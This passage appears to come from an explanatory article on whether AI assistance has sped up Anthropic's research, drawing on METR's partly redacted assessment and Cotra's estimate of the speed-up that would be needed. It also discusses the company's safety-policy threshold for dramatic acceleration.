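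Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to the Korean summary, partway through the assessment Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it allocates compute. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who favoured a cause other than AI, but the company redacted that cause too.

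So far, it is hard to tell from the shape of the curve why Anthropic's progress sped up. A lasting faster pace isn't evidence of AI assistance, since OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when coding agents were still weak. If Anthropic only caught up on reasoning training, its line should stay straight at the new slope, but if better models keep speeding up research, the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay's best guess is that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2-fold. That would fit the second explanation, but the guess rests on very few models.

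In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who didn't work on the assessment, offers a different kind of check by asking how much help AI would have to give.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows as before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which is what we get if compute used to contribute between half as much as methods and equally much.
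2. Better methods need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement. Cotra uses a cautious range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for now is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement makes METR's explanation more plausible, but the calculation depends on a simple model of research, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

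The cause of any acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold requires that progress runs at twice its earlier rate and that AI is a plausible reason. A better-fitting curve could settle only the first condition. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.
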